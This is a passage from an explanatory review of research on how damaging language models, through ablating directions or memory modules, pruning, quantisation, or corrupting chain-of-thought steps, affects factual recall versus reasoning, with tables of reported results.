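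*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) notes from earlier work that trained networks typically have a few strongly curved directions and many that are almost flat. The edit, which keeps 60% of the curvature, may therefore delete most of the pairs in those matrices while leaving the most widely used ones untouched.

The table shows how much of its original accuracy the edited model retained.

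| Task | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% |

The researchers had searched for settings that suppressed recitation while keeping the model's general performance, so the differences among the other tasks are more informative than the fall in recitation. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, from 19.0 to 22.8.

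TriviaQA allows a clean comparison because it has the same sort of question with and without a source. After the edit, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit harmed fact recall more than the ability to find and use a supplied fact, which stayed largely intact.

Some kinds of fact recall were much more fragile than others. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the rarest, which linked companies to their chief executives, fell by 78% of its original level. Common facts may be sturdier because they use directions that many inputs share. The ordering of relations by frequency comes from an older model trained on different data, so the link between frequency and fragility is approximate.

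### When the reasoning survives and the sum fails

One school problem shows how the edit could harm the model's maths. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find how many sheep the three cities have in total. Before the edit, the model worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 260. After the edit, it wrote the same steps and the same final addition, but gave the total as 220.

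The model kept the plan of the solution and got two multiplications right, but failed at a single addition. Merullo and colleagues caution that other answers changed more, so this example doesn't show how often the damage takes this form. The wider results are consistent with it, though. Accuracy on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, only 40% of its original level. On MMLU-Pro, maths accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science stayed at about 26%.

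There are at least two possible explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised many sums, so that the edit deleted stored answers. Or it may calculate sums with a precise method that few other tasks use, which would still be inference. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their edit can't distinguish between these explanations. Low curvature shows that few inputs use a direction, which could be true of a stored answer or a specialised rule.

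The evidence that logic survives the edit is good but uneven. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false) and from 56.4% to 60.8% on puzzles about the order of three objects. Other tests could show little loss because the original model already scored about as well as guessing. It scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2% when it had to track three, five and seven objects as people swapped them.

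The study also lacks the most useful control, a random removal of the same size from the same layers. It includes a rival edit, BalancedSubnet, which is trained to switch off individual weights that help the model recite chosen passages. BalancedSubnet cut recitation to 6% on passages from the same source that were not used to train it, while the model kept 98% of its accuracy on TriviaQA and 90% of its accuracy on GSM8K school maths problems. So removing recitation need not do much harm to factual recall or maths. But after BalancedSubnet, the model could still recite 60% of a separate set of famous quotations, compared with 16% after the curvature edit.

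The two edits also produced different kinds of failure, which suggests that whether a damaged memory fails visibly can depend on how the damage occurs. After BalancedSubnet, the model often repeated the word "measure" when it would have recited a passage, which made the damage obvious. After the curvature edit, it usually wrote fluent text. Given the start of the first Harry Potter novel, it placed Privet Drive in London, then continued the original sentence. This resembles a confident wrong retrieval, though the researchers did not measure the model's confidence.

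A failed recitation also doesn't prove that the memory is gone. After the curvature edit, changing the prompt's position doubled the average length of verbatim recitation, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The researchers do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

An image model trained with 10% of its labels replaced at random learned most of the false ones. On those images, the edit cut the rate at which it gave the memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the rate at which it gave the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Similarly, in the addition model that Du and colleagues studied, a general computation could take over when a memorised answer failed. Removing part of a network can therefore improve it if that part was overriding a sound rule.

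### Switching off a separate memory

Some recent language models have a separate memory module that researchers can switch off, which should make a damage test easier to interpret.

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a module called Engram into a model with 26.7 billion weights, about 5.7 billion of which are in a table of stored vectors. At each position, Engram uses the last two or three tokens to pick rows from the table. The same phrase always maps to the same rows, but different phrases may share a row, so the table can return something irrelevant.

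A gate controls how much of the retrieved vector enters the hidden state. It compares the hidden state $h_t$ with $k_t$, a transformed copy of the retrieved vector:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\left(\frac{\operatorname{norm}(h_t)^\top \operatorname{norm}(k_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $\operatorname{norm}$ rescales each vector, $d$ is their length and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The gate opens when the memory fits the context and moves towards zero when they conflict. In examples, it opened at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

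Cheng and colleagues then suppressed Engram's output in a trained model and left everything else unchanged. The model retained 29–44% of its original performance on tests of factual knowledge, lowest on TriviaQA, and 81–93% on reading comprehension. Like the curvature edit, this did less damage to answers that depend on supplied text than to answers from memory, but the gap was much bigger.

The comparison somewhat overstates the gap if the reading tests are multiple choice, as is C3, the best preserved of them. A model that guessed on such a test would still keep part of its score, whereas a guess on TriviaQA is almost always wrong. But even a generous allowance for guessing would not explain the difference between 93% and 29%.

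A more serious problem is that the model had never run without its memory. The rest of the network had learned to rely on Engram's output, so removing it may disrupt other computations as well as remove knowledge. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues concentrated on facts and reading, where the results were clearest, and did not draw conclusions about tasks that mix several abilities. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well the model would handle long derivations without Engram.

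The evidence shows that fact recall depends on Engram. This is a weaker claim than the Engram paper's conclusion that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge. Engram's lookup table responds to short phrases, many of them names. Without it, the model might fail to recognise "Alexander the Great" and so be unable to retrieve facts about him stored elsewhere. The test cannot distinguish this failure from the loss of the facts themselves.

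Removing a part after training shows what the model has come to depend on, but seeing what it could have done another way requires training a model without that part. A model trained without Engram, with the same total number of weights, scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, against 50.7% for the Engram model, so a network can learn these facts without a separate table. Engram made a larger difference on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where it raised the score from 50.9% to 55.9%. The researchers attribute this to the table saving the early layers from having to assemble familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network free for other work.

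A similar module can also be nearly useless. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models, Logos and Praxis, that had an Engram-type memory and learned to make almost no use of it. By the end of training, the average gate value was at most 0.0141, and the memory changed the hidden states by less than 0.85% of their size. The developers attribute this partly to early layers that combined neighbouring tokens before the memory could help. Removing the memory did almost no harm, and the developers released both models without it.

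A module's name is therefore no evidence of what a trained model uses it for. This matters outside research prototypes, since *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers. A tester can read the gates before switching anything off. A gate that stays almost shut suggests the module does little, but an ablation is the better test of whether the model needs it.

### Damaging a memory little by little

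Suppressing a whole module shows only the effect of complete damage. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, measured the effects of partial damage in a small model trained on about 40,000 invented facts. Some questions required one fact and others required two, like the earlier question about the crush of Adam's mentor.

The model's memory consisted of 128 experts, small networks that each held some of the facts. A router chose two of them for each query. The model read from the memory up to three times per question, so it could find the intermediate person on the first read and use that result on the second.

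Niu deleted random weights from the experts in five trained copies of the model, using three random selections at each intermediate dose. The table gives average accuracy.

| Expert weights deleted | Single facts | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 79.1% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 11.6% | 0.1% |
| All | 2.0% | 0.1% |

When a quarter of the weights were removed, the model lost about a third of its ability to combine facts, but a test of single facts would have shown no damage. When half were removed, it could still recall most facts but could combine almost none. This contradicts the expectation that lookup fails before inference.

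Compounded single-fact losses don't explain the difference. After the 50% deletion, both facts in a two-step question should survive about 63% of the time ($0.791^2$), if the losses are independent. Multiplying by the undamaged model's 80.7% gives an expected score of about 50%, far above the 2% Niu measured. The reason may be that the single-fact test counts an answer as right whenever the correct name ranks first. Damage could leave the correct name in first place but make the hidden state too noisy for the next step to use. Niu did not test this explanation.

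The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the single facts had all appeared in training while the two-step questions were new combinations. The extra fragility on two-step questions may come partly from their novelty rather than from the second step. Testing familiar two-step questions under the same damage would help separate the two effects.

A network can also lose access to facts it still stores. When Niu zeroed only the router, which is about 0.15% of the size of the memory, recall fell to 1.3%, which was as harmful as deleting every expert. In a more precise test, suppressing the main expert for a fact throughout the computation cut recall to 17% on average. Suppressing the wrong expert had no effect, so the harm depended on which expert was suppressed.

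"Switching off the memory" can mean different things. When Niu suppressed the memory's final output, the model still recalled 33% of the facts, compared with 2% when Niu set the experts' weights to zero and left the router in place. A report that a model "loses its memory" therefore needs to specify where the researchers cut the connection. As with Engram, a related model with no separate memory could still learn the facts, recalling 99.8% of them.

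Niu also damaged ordinary models without a memory module. They still recalled 96% of single facts after losing 6.4 million random weights, but only 37% after losing 12.8 million and 19% after losing 14.4 million. With the most weights deleted, the three trained copies averaged between 1.5% and 43%. Recall held up well at first and then collapsed, at a point that varied from copy to copy. Random deletion also damages the computation that reads a question and produces an answer, so the drop in recall doesn't show that the facts themselves were lost.

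### Which damage reveals what

Different kinds of damage to a network test different things, so finding out whether the network does a task by lookup or inference usually takes more than one kind.

| What the tester removes | What a loss can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random units or weights | How much spare capacity the task has | Whether a few shared parts are essential |
| The most important directions | Whether many answers rely on the same parts | Whether those parts store facts or carry out a rule |
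| Rarely used directions | Which tasks need specialised structure | Whether that structure is a stored item or a narrow rule |
| A whole memory module | Which tasks the trained model relies on it for | Whether the module holds the facts or helps to reach them |
| A growing share of a memory | Whether combining facts fails before recalling them | Whether the second step or its novelty causes the extra loss |

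Comparing a damaged model's answers to different questions is often more useful than comparing the effects of removing different parts. A tester can damage the model once, then ask for a fact from memory, ask for it again with the source text supplied, and set a problem that combines it with another fact. If the model succeeds only when given the text, it can still use the fact but can no longer recall it. If it can recall single facts but not combine them, the damage has affected the connection between recall and reasoning.

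This also explains most of the apparent conflict between the language-model studies. Inference survived the curvature edit and the loss of Engram mainly when the prompt contained the information the model needed. It failed in the sheep problem, where the model had to supply a sum, and in Niu's model, which had to supply two stored facts. How well inference survives damage depends on where its inputs come from, so a benchmark that supplies every premise will overstate how well a damaged model can reason when it must supply some of them itself.

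## What compressing a whole model breaks first

Compressed models are widely used, unlike models that researchers have ablated. Large models need expensive hardware, and reasoning models add to the cost by writing long chains of thought (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Reasoning Models*). Developers can reduce this cost by compressing a model so that it stores less information, but this usually damages the whole network rather than one chosen part. Researchers disagree about whether facts or reasoning suffer first, largely because they have tested different abilities.

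### Four ways to shrink a model

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and the share it removes is called the sparsity. Two common methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, run sample text (calibration data) through the model to decide which weights it can spare. If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix, $\hat{W}$ is the pruned version and $X$ holds the inputs that the sample text produces, the aim is to keep this error small:

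$$\lVert(\hat{W} - W)X\rVert^2$$

SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes, while Wanda leaves them unchanged. Both are likely to remove weights that matter only for text unlike the sample.

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores numbers less precisely, often in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. It can round the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass between layers as the model runs) or both. A simple version rounds each number $h_j$ to a multiple of a step size $s$:

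$$Q(h_j) = s \cdot \operatorname{round}(h_j/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max_j |h_j|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

With $b = 4$ bits, each number is rounded to a whole multiple of a step size, from −7 to 7 times the step. If the largest number is 70, the step is 10, so 23 becomes 20 and 4 becomes 0. One unusually large number can therefore make many small ones round to 0. To prevent this, some methods first apply a rotation, which spreads large values across many positions.

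Layer removal deletes whole layers from the model. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student may start as a cut-down copy of the teacher, as in Nvidia's Minitron models, or as a different model that is trained on the teacher's written answers, as in DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1.

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared the savings from quantisation and pruning on Llama-3.1-8B. Quantisation, which here meant storing the weights in 4 bits, shrank the model from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes. Pruning, which meant setting half the weights to zero, saved no space and made the model only 2% faster, unless the zeros followed a regular pattern that the hardware could exploit. This helps explain why deployed models usually use quantisation and why results from pruning may not apply to them.

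### Two opposite results

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion weights to find the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original level.

| Task | Highest sparsity within the limit |
|---|---|
| Answering factual questions from memory | 30–40% |
| Answering with the source text supplied | 50–60% |
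| Answering from a text that contradicts the real facts | 70% |
| Learning a classification rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

The contradictory texts are a useful check because a model that recalled the real fact would answer incorrectly. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern. Using a model with 13 billion weights instead of 30 billion reduced accuracy on recall by more than 5%, but a model with 6.7 billion weights stayed within that limit when it had the source text. Jin and colleagues suggest that every extra fact needs extra weights, while one small mechanism may handle many kinds of learning from a prompt.

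Von Rad and colleagues found the reverse. Llama-3.1-8B retained 83.66% of its original performance on knowledge tests but only 40.15% on reasoning tests after Wanda set half its weights to zero. Minitron-Depth, which Nvidia made by removing half the layers and then distilling, retained 92.25% on knowledge and 46.96% on reasoning.

The choice of pruning method can't explain the conflict, because both studies used SparseGPT and Wanda. Their tests and models differed much more.

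### Recognising an answer and producing one

The knowledge score in *UNICOMP* averages five multiple-choice tests. Only MMLU and two sets of school science questions test much taught knowledge, while the other two test everyday common sense. The software compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, so the model never has to write an answer. Jin's recall tests required the model to write the answer, and a model can often recognise a fact it can't recall.

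Multiple-choice scores also include lucky guesses. If $a$ is the original accuracy, $a'$ the accuracy after compression and $g$ the score from guessing, a fairer measure is

$$\text{corrected retention} = \frac{a' - g}{a - g}$$

Wanda cut Llama's MMLU score from 61.4% to 40.6%, so the model kept 66% of its original score. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 25%, and the model kept only 43% of its margin above that. Correcting for guessing on all five tests lowers knowledge retention from 84% to about 72%.

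The correction lowers the reasoning figure even more, from 40% to about 17%, because one of the three reasoning tests, GPQA, is also multiple choice and the pruned model scored below chance on it. For Minitron-Depth, the corrected figures are about 86% and 30%. Guessing therefore inflates both scores but doesn't explain the gap between them.

How a test scores answers also affects which layers appear to matter. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers at different depths from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then scored the same MMLU questions in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the options, only the first few layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle or deep layers also caused large losses. Some of those losses may have come from badly formatted answers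 rather than missing knowledge, but the experiment shows that scoring by option probabilities can miss damage to a model.

Song and colleagues also conclude that knowledge depends on early layers and reasoning on later ones. The evidence is weaker, because they mostly scored knowledge by comparing probabilities and reasoning by having the model write answers. Their MMLU result suggests that this difference in scoring alone could produce much of the pattern. On MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, removing layers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by at most about 6 points on the standard measure. On GSM8K, where the model had to write out its working, the largest drops were about 60 points.

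### One step or many

Recognition helps explain why knowledge looked robust in *UNICOMP*, but not why reasoning did so badly there when Jin's models could still use their prompts. Jin's tasks needed a short answer, whereas GSM8K and MATH-500, a harder maths test, need a chain of correct steps. Suppose pruning lowers accuracy per step from 99% to 95%. A one-step task loses 4% of its accuracy, which is within Jin's limit, but a ten-step derivation falls from about 90% to 60% if errors compound.

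In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) tested recall and reasoning in the same model, a 70-billion-weight Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which they pruned to increasing sparsity with SparseGPT. They tested recall with MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, and had the model answer from memory. They tested reasoning with AIME, a maths competition; FOLIO, which tests logic from supplied premises; and Temporal Sequences, which asks when a person was free, given a timeline.

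| Sparsity | MuSiQue, exact answers | AIME | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0% | 63.3% | 78.8% | 100.0% |
| 30% | 14.0% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 6.0% | 56.7% | 73.9% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 70.9% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 95.6% |
| 70% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 15.6% |

Answers from memory collapsed first, then long mathematical derivations, then reasoning from supplied premises. This order is consistent with Jin's results and with the severe maths losses in *UNICOMP*.

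The difference between the first two is uncertain. The MuSiQue test had 100 questions and AIME had 30, and the table shows a single run, so the fall from 14% to 6% on MuSiQue amounts to eight answers. MuSiQue also tests whether a model can combine facts as well as recall them. In Niu's work on damaged memory, the ability to combine facts failed well before the ability to recall single facts, and the same may have happened here.

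There is better evidence that long or difficult derivations are more fragile than short ones. With half its weights pruned by SparseGPT, the distilled Llama kept 42% of its original AIME score in Zhang's test and 95% of its score on the much easier GSM8K in *UNICOMP*. AIME problems are harder as well as needing longer solutions, so compounding errors may not be the only cause of the gap.

Model size matters too. After Wanda removed half the weights, Qwen3-0.6B kept 12% of its GSM8K score and Qwen3-14B kept 88%. The main Llama model in *UNICOMP* had 8 billion weights, fewer than any of the four models in Jin's main tests. But size doesn't always protect a model, since SparseGPT cut the 32-billion-weight Qwen3's score from 72% to under 1%.

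### What the training and calibration data protect

Some of the reasoning loss comes from how a pruning method chooses which weights to keep. SparseGPT and Wanda base this choice on calibration data, which is normally general web text. When von Rad and colleagues used maths and science questions instead, SparseGPT-pruned Llama at the same sparsity scored 55.0% on GSM8K rather than 36.9%, and 56.9% on MMLU rather than 48.3%. The new calibration data included GSM8K training questions, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

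Retraining after pruning can hide a loss in a similar way. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) examined pruned models that their developers had mostly retrained on GSM8K. The models did reasonably well on GSM8K but often produced nonsense on tests of science and common sense. A test that resembles the retraining data will therefore miss much of the damage.

Performance after distillation also depends on which parts of the model a developer removes beforehand. Minitron-Width keeps all the layers but makes them narrower, while Minitron-Depth removes whole layers. Both had about half the original weights and went through the same kind of distillation, but Minitron-Width scored 51.6% on GSM8K and Minitron-Depth scored 30.0%. A model with fewer layers can do fewer steps of computation in sequence, which may be why Minitron-Depth did worse.

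When a model is distilled into a different one, it is harder to tell whether compression caused the student's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues compared R1-distilled Llama-70B with R1-distilled Qwen-32B. The two models scored almost the same on AIME, at 65.6% and 64.4%, but Llama answered 13.3% of the MuSiQue questions exactly and Qwen only 2.7%. The researchers conclude that having fewer weights harms knowledge more than reasoning. But Llama and Qwen also had different training data before distillation, and a student's factual knowledge comes largely from that earlier training, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation removed facts from Qwen.

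### What rounding removes

Quantisation to 8 bits usually does little harm. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 8-bit weights recalled facts about as well as the originals, while most 4-bit versions did somewhat worse, especially in smaller models. Recall fell most for relations that a model already recalled imperfectly. In *UNICOMP*, two methods that stored Llama's weights in 4 bits kept more than 99% of its score on multiple-choice knowledge tests but only 81–87% of its reasoning score.

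Results on free recall are less reassuring. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded activations to 4 bits in four small models. Developers commonly judge such models by perplexity, which rose by 6–16% at the best settings. Accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10–23%. It fell by at most 6% on questions about a short passage, but by 8–15% on long documents. This is close to Jin's pattern, although rounding clearly also damages a model's ability to find an answer in a long prompt.

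The lost facts were mostly rare ones. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact if none of the other three models knew it as if all three did. Random noise of the same size removed the same sort of fact, so rare facts seem to be fragile in general. Losing them barely changes perplexity because it mostly reflects common patterns in text.

Perplexity is still useful for comparing compression settings on the same model. In 33 of 34 such comparisons, the setting that raised perplexity more also lost more recall. But perplexity is a poor measure of how much the model has lost, and it can mislead when rounding erases many small values. Two versions of Qwen3-1.7B had similar perplexity but differed by 11 points on trivia questions, because one had no rotation to spread out large values.

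Rounding weights more aggressively can damage recall as badly as pruning. In Zhang's distilled Llama-70B, 4-bit weights left AIME scores almost unchanged and cut exact MuSiQue answers from 13.3% to 10–12%. With 3-bit weights, MuSiQue fell to 5–6%, about the same as after pruning half the weights. AIME fell to 47–54%, roughly twice the score of the pruned models. Zhang and colleagues recommend quantisation for tasks that need stored knowledge because it keeps every weight, but their 3-bit results suggest this advice holds only for milder rounding.

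Damage to a few shared weights can also have widespread effects. Rounding one matrix in the last layer of an 8-billion-weight model to 3 bits cut the model's average score on the three reasoning tests from 65.2% to 48.9%, although the matrix held only 0.7% of the weights. The location of the damage mattered as well as the amount, as it did in the tests that removed a network's most important directions.

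### Pruned models that do not stop

A model's reasoning score can fall because it gives more wrong answers or because it leaves more answers unfinished. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in several pruned reasoning models, allowing each up to 16,384 tokens per problem. On difficult maths problems that the original 7-billion-weight Qwen model had solved, raising sparsity from 50% to 60% increased unfinished answers from 3.8% to 16.8%, but wrong finished answers only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

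Many unfinished attempts had looped, repeating earlier paragraphs. At 60% sparsity, about 40% of them had already stated the correct answer, typically within the first 13% of the text. The pruned models could also still identify where to stop when given the original model's reasoning, assigning the end-of-reasoning token a probability above 0.85 at the right place. At 70% sparsity, this probability fell to 0.13 or less, so heavier pruning damages the stopping signal as well.

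Raising the token limit to 65,536 barely changed the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight model at 50% sparsity on AIME problems. The share of attempts it failed to finish fell from 42.5% to 12.5%, but most of the additional finished answers were wrong.

The failure to stop explains only part of the loss. Pruning the 14-billion-weight model to 60% sparsity lowered its score on MATH-500's harder problems from 88.4% to 67.6%. About 20% of attempts didn't finish, and 39% of those contained the right answer, so stopping at that answer could have recovered about eight of the 21 lost points. Nguyen and colleagues recovered five by adjusting the model's hidden states to make it more likely to finish. Across maths and coding tests, the same adjustment raised the pruned model's average from 44.0% to 47.1%, still far below the original model's 71.9%.

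These loops support the common expectation that inference fails visibly, at least under pruning. Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in heavily pruned models, some repeating one sentence until they reached the token limit. A simple check for repetition or missing answers would catch such failures, but not a finished derivation with a wrong step or a rare fact that compression had replaced with another plausible answer. The recall tests scored only whether answers matched, so they can't show how confidently the compressed models gave wrong ones.

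### What to measure before and after compression

Developers should test the exact compressed model they plan to release, because a result for 4-bit weights may not hold once they also round activations. They should give the original and compressed models the same questions, prompts and token limit, and use questions that don't resemble the calibration or retraining data.

Developers can test a compressed model on each fact from memory, with a passage that contains the fact, and as a multiple-choice question. If the model fails only when answering from memory, supplying documents may make up for the loss. If it also fails with the passage, documents alone won't help. Rare facts need a separate score because the model can lose them while its average score hardly changes.

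To test reasoning, developers can supply all the facts and vary the number of steps, for example using problems with two, eight and 32 steps. An accuracy loss that is small on short problems and grows with length suggests that errors are compounding. A second set of problems should require the model to recall the facts it uses. Developers should score each attempt as right, wrong or unfinished, and note any loops.

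Multiple-choice results need the correction for guessing. It also helps to count losses (questions the model answered correctly only before compression) and gains (those it answered correctly only afterwards), because a small net change can hide many altered answers. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, losses outnumbered gains by 3 to 17 times, which is much stronger evidence of damage than a slightly lower average. Small tests need repeated runs because one changed answer on a 30-problem test such as AIME moves the score by more than three points.

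## What happens when the written reasoning is damaged

Ablation and compression damage a model's weights, but researchers can also leave the weights intact and damage the chain of thought. They take a chain that led to a correct answer, corrupt one step, delete the steps after it and make the model continue. If the model relies on what it has written, the corrupted step should lead to a wrong answer unless the model corrects the error.

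*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) gives an example in which a woman has five apples and buys three more. The reasoning step is changed to say that she buys seven and has 12. A model that continues with 12 apples has propagated the error. A model that points out that she bought three apples, not seven, has corrected it. A model that continues with eight apples and never mentions the change has silently bypassed it. Correction and bypass both lead to the right answer, so you can't tell them apart from the final answer alone.

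### Recovery in reasoning models

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 1,157 maths, science and logic problems that every model had already solved. They cut each chain of thought at roughly 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, interfered with it in one of seven ways and sampled eight continuations. A model passed a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were right.

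The models still gave the right answer most of the time under every kind of interference, and larger models generally did better. When the researchers inserted a wrong step after the first 30% of a logic chain, eight of the nine models were right at least 94% of the time, and the smallest was right 63% of the time. When they inserted five wrong steps and let the model write a paragraph after each, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B stayed at 99%, while the smallest model fell to 46%.

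The pass rate depended mostly on which model continued the chain. QwQ-32B had a pass rate of 97% when it continued damaged chains from the smallest model. The smallest model had a pass rate of 67% when it continued chains from QwQ-32B, barely higher than its 65% with its own chains.

Early damage did more harm than late damage. One likely reason is that a model may already have settled on its answer before late damage occurs. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models often reach a stable, high-confidence answer well before they stop writing, and that the later steps don't change its probability.

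Von Recum and colleagues scored only final answers, so their results don't show whether the models corrected the damage or bypassed it. They also chose problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights can solve. These are probably easy for a model with 32 billion, which may not need its written steps to solve them.

### Expressions of doubt

After an interruption, the models often wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". One model, given a paragraph about the American Civil War in the middle of a number puzzle, wrote that the paragraph had nothing to do with its problem and went back to the puzzle. Von Recum and colleagues used another language model to count sentences that expressed doubt. These made up about 15% of sentences in undamaged chains. The share rose sharply after most kinds of interference and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in chains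 that went on to reach the right answer.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The researchers had another model reword the whole chain up to the cut while keeping its content, which removed many of the hesitations. Only 7% of the reworded sentences expressed doubt, and about 8% of the sentences the models wrote next did. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other interference, including false steps.

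The researchers conclude that doubt is a central part of recovery. The paraphrasing result is some evidence for this, but rewording changes much more than the number of hesitations. A model that compared 100 pairs of chains in each subject also classified 2–8% of the paraphrases as not preserving the reasoning, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

Adding the word "Wait" after the damage is a more direct test. On logic problems, it raised the pass rate by 21 percentage points when the researchers had inserted the start of an unrelated chain of reasoning early on. After a wrong step, it added at most one point, though most models already recovered so often that they had little room to improve. Expressing doubt helps a model return to its problem after a digression, but there is much less evidence that it helps a model find a mistake.

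*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that inserting a statement of low confidence steered four ordinary chat models away from wrong paths, but the models seldom produced such statements when they needed them. Even with the error located, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

### The cost of recovery

A model can recover its accuracy but write more text in doing so. The table shows how each kind of interference changed the length of the reasoning. Each figure is the median across the nine models in von Recum's tests and excludes the inserted text.

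| Interference | Median change in length |
|---|---|
| A correct step written by another model | +6% |
| A paraphrase of the whole chain so far | −37% |
| Random characters in the last step | +18% |
| An unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +158% |
| A wrong step | +16% |
| An invented mathematical fact | +20% |
| The start of an unrelated chain of thought | +35% |

Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph increased the amount of text models wrote by over 200% on average. The smallest model and Phi-4-reasoning-plus account for much of that increase, as each wrote more than seven times as much as before. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also wrote five times as much after a correct step, so its problem was probably the interruption rather than the irrelevant text. Wrong steps and invented facts added about as much text as random characters did, and far less than a Wikipedia paragraph. A small increase after a mistake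 may mean that the model didn't detect it.

### When the error propagates

Jia and Mu classified both what the model did after the damage and whether its answer was right. They tested Gemma-2-9B, a chat model without special training in long reasoning, on problems it had solved in at least three written steps. They changed a number or an operator in GSM8K solutions, and inserted false statements into MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard solutions, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. This gave them 21,238 continuations.

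| Task | Accuracy before damage | Silent bypass | Correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Propagation was more common on the tasks where the model was less accurate to begin with. But the researchers had damaged GSM8K in a different way from the other two, so either the difficulty of the task or the type of damage could explain its low rate. To separate them, they tried both types of damage on GSM8K and on the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. These are the propagation rates:

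| Type of damage | GSM8K (easier) | Multi-step arithmetic (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of damage propagated more often on the harder task. The type of damage also mattered on hard arithmetic, where a changed number or operator propagated three and a half times as often as a false statement. Jia and Mu's statistical model understates this effect, attributing 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of damage. On BIG-Bench Hard's logic and counting tasks, numerical changes did slightly less harm than false statements. A false number seems to be most dangerous when the next step depends on it. The size of the error hardly mattered, since adding one to a number did about as much harm as more than doubling it.

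The sixteenfold difference between 3.9% and 64.5% is probably overstated as well, because most of the GSM8K edits swapped an operator, which rarely caused a wrong answer. Edits that changed a number propagated 8.6% of the time on GSM8K, and counting only those would make the difference about sevenfold.

The format and the type of damage are the same across MMLU subjects, but propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to more than 50% in college mathematics and "global facts". The hardest subjects had fewer than 100 continuations each. Many MMLU questions depend on recall, so a false statement may propagate because the model has no firmly stored fact to contradict it, rather than because the reasoning is long.

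Difficulty here is relative to the model. On all three tasks, Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma and propagated more errors, up to 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 propagated only 2.7% to 16.8%, although it was also less accurate than Gemma before its reasoning was damaged. Training on long reasoning therefore seems to reduce propagation.

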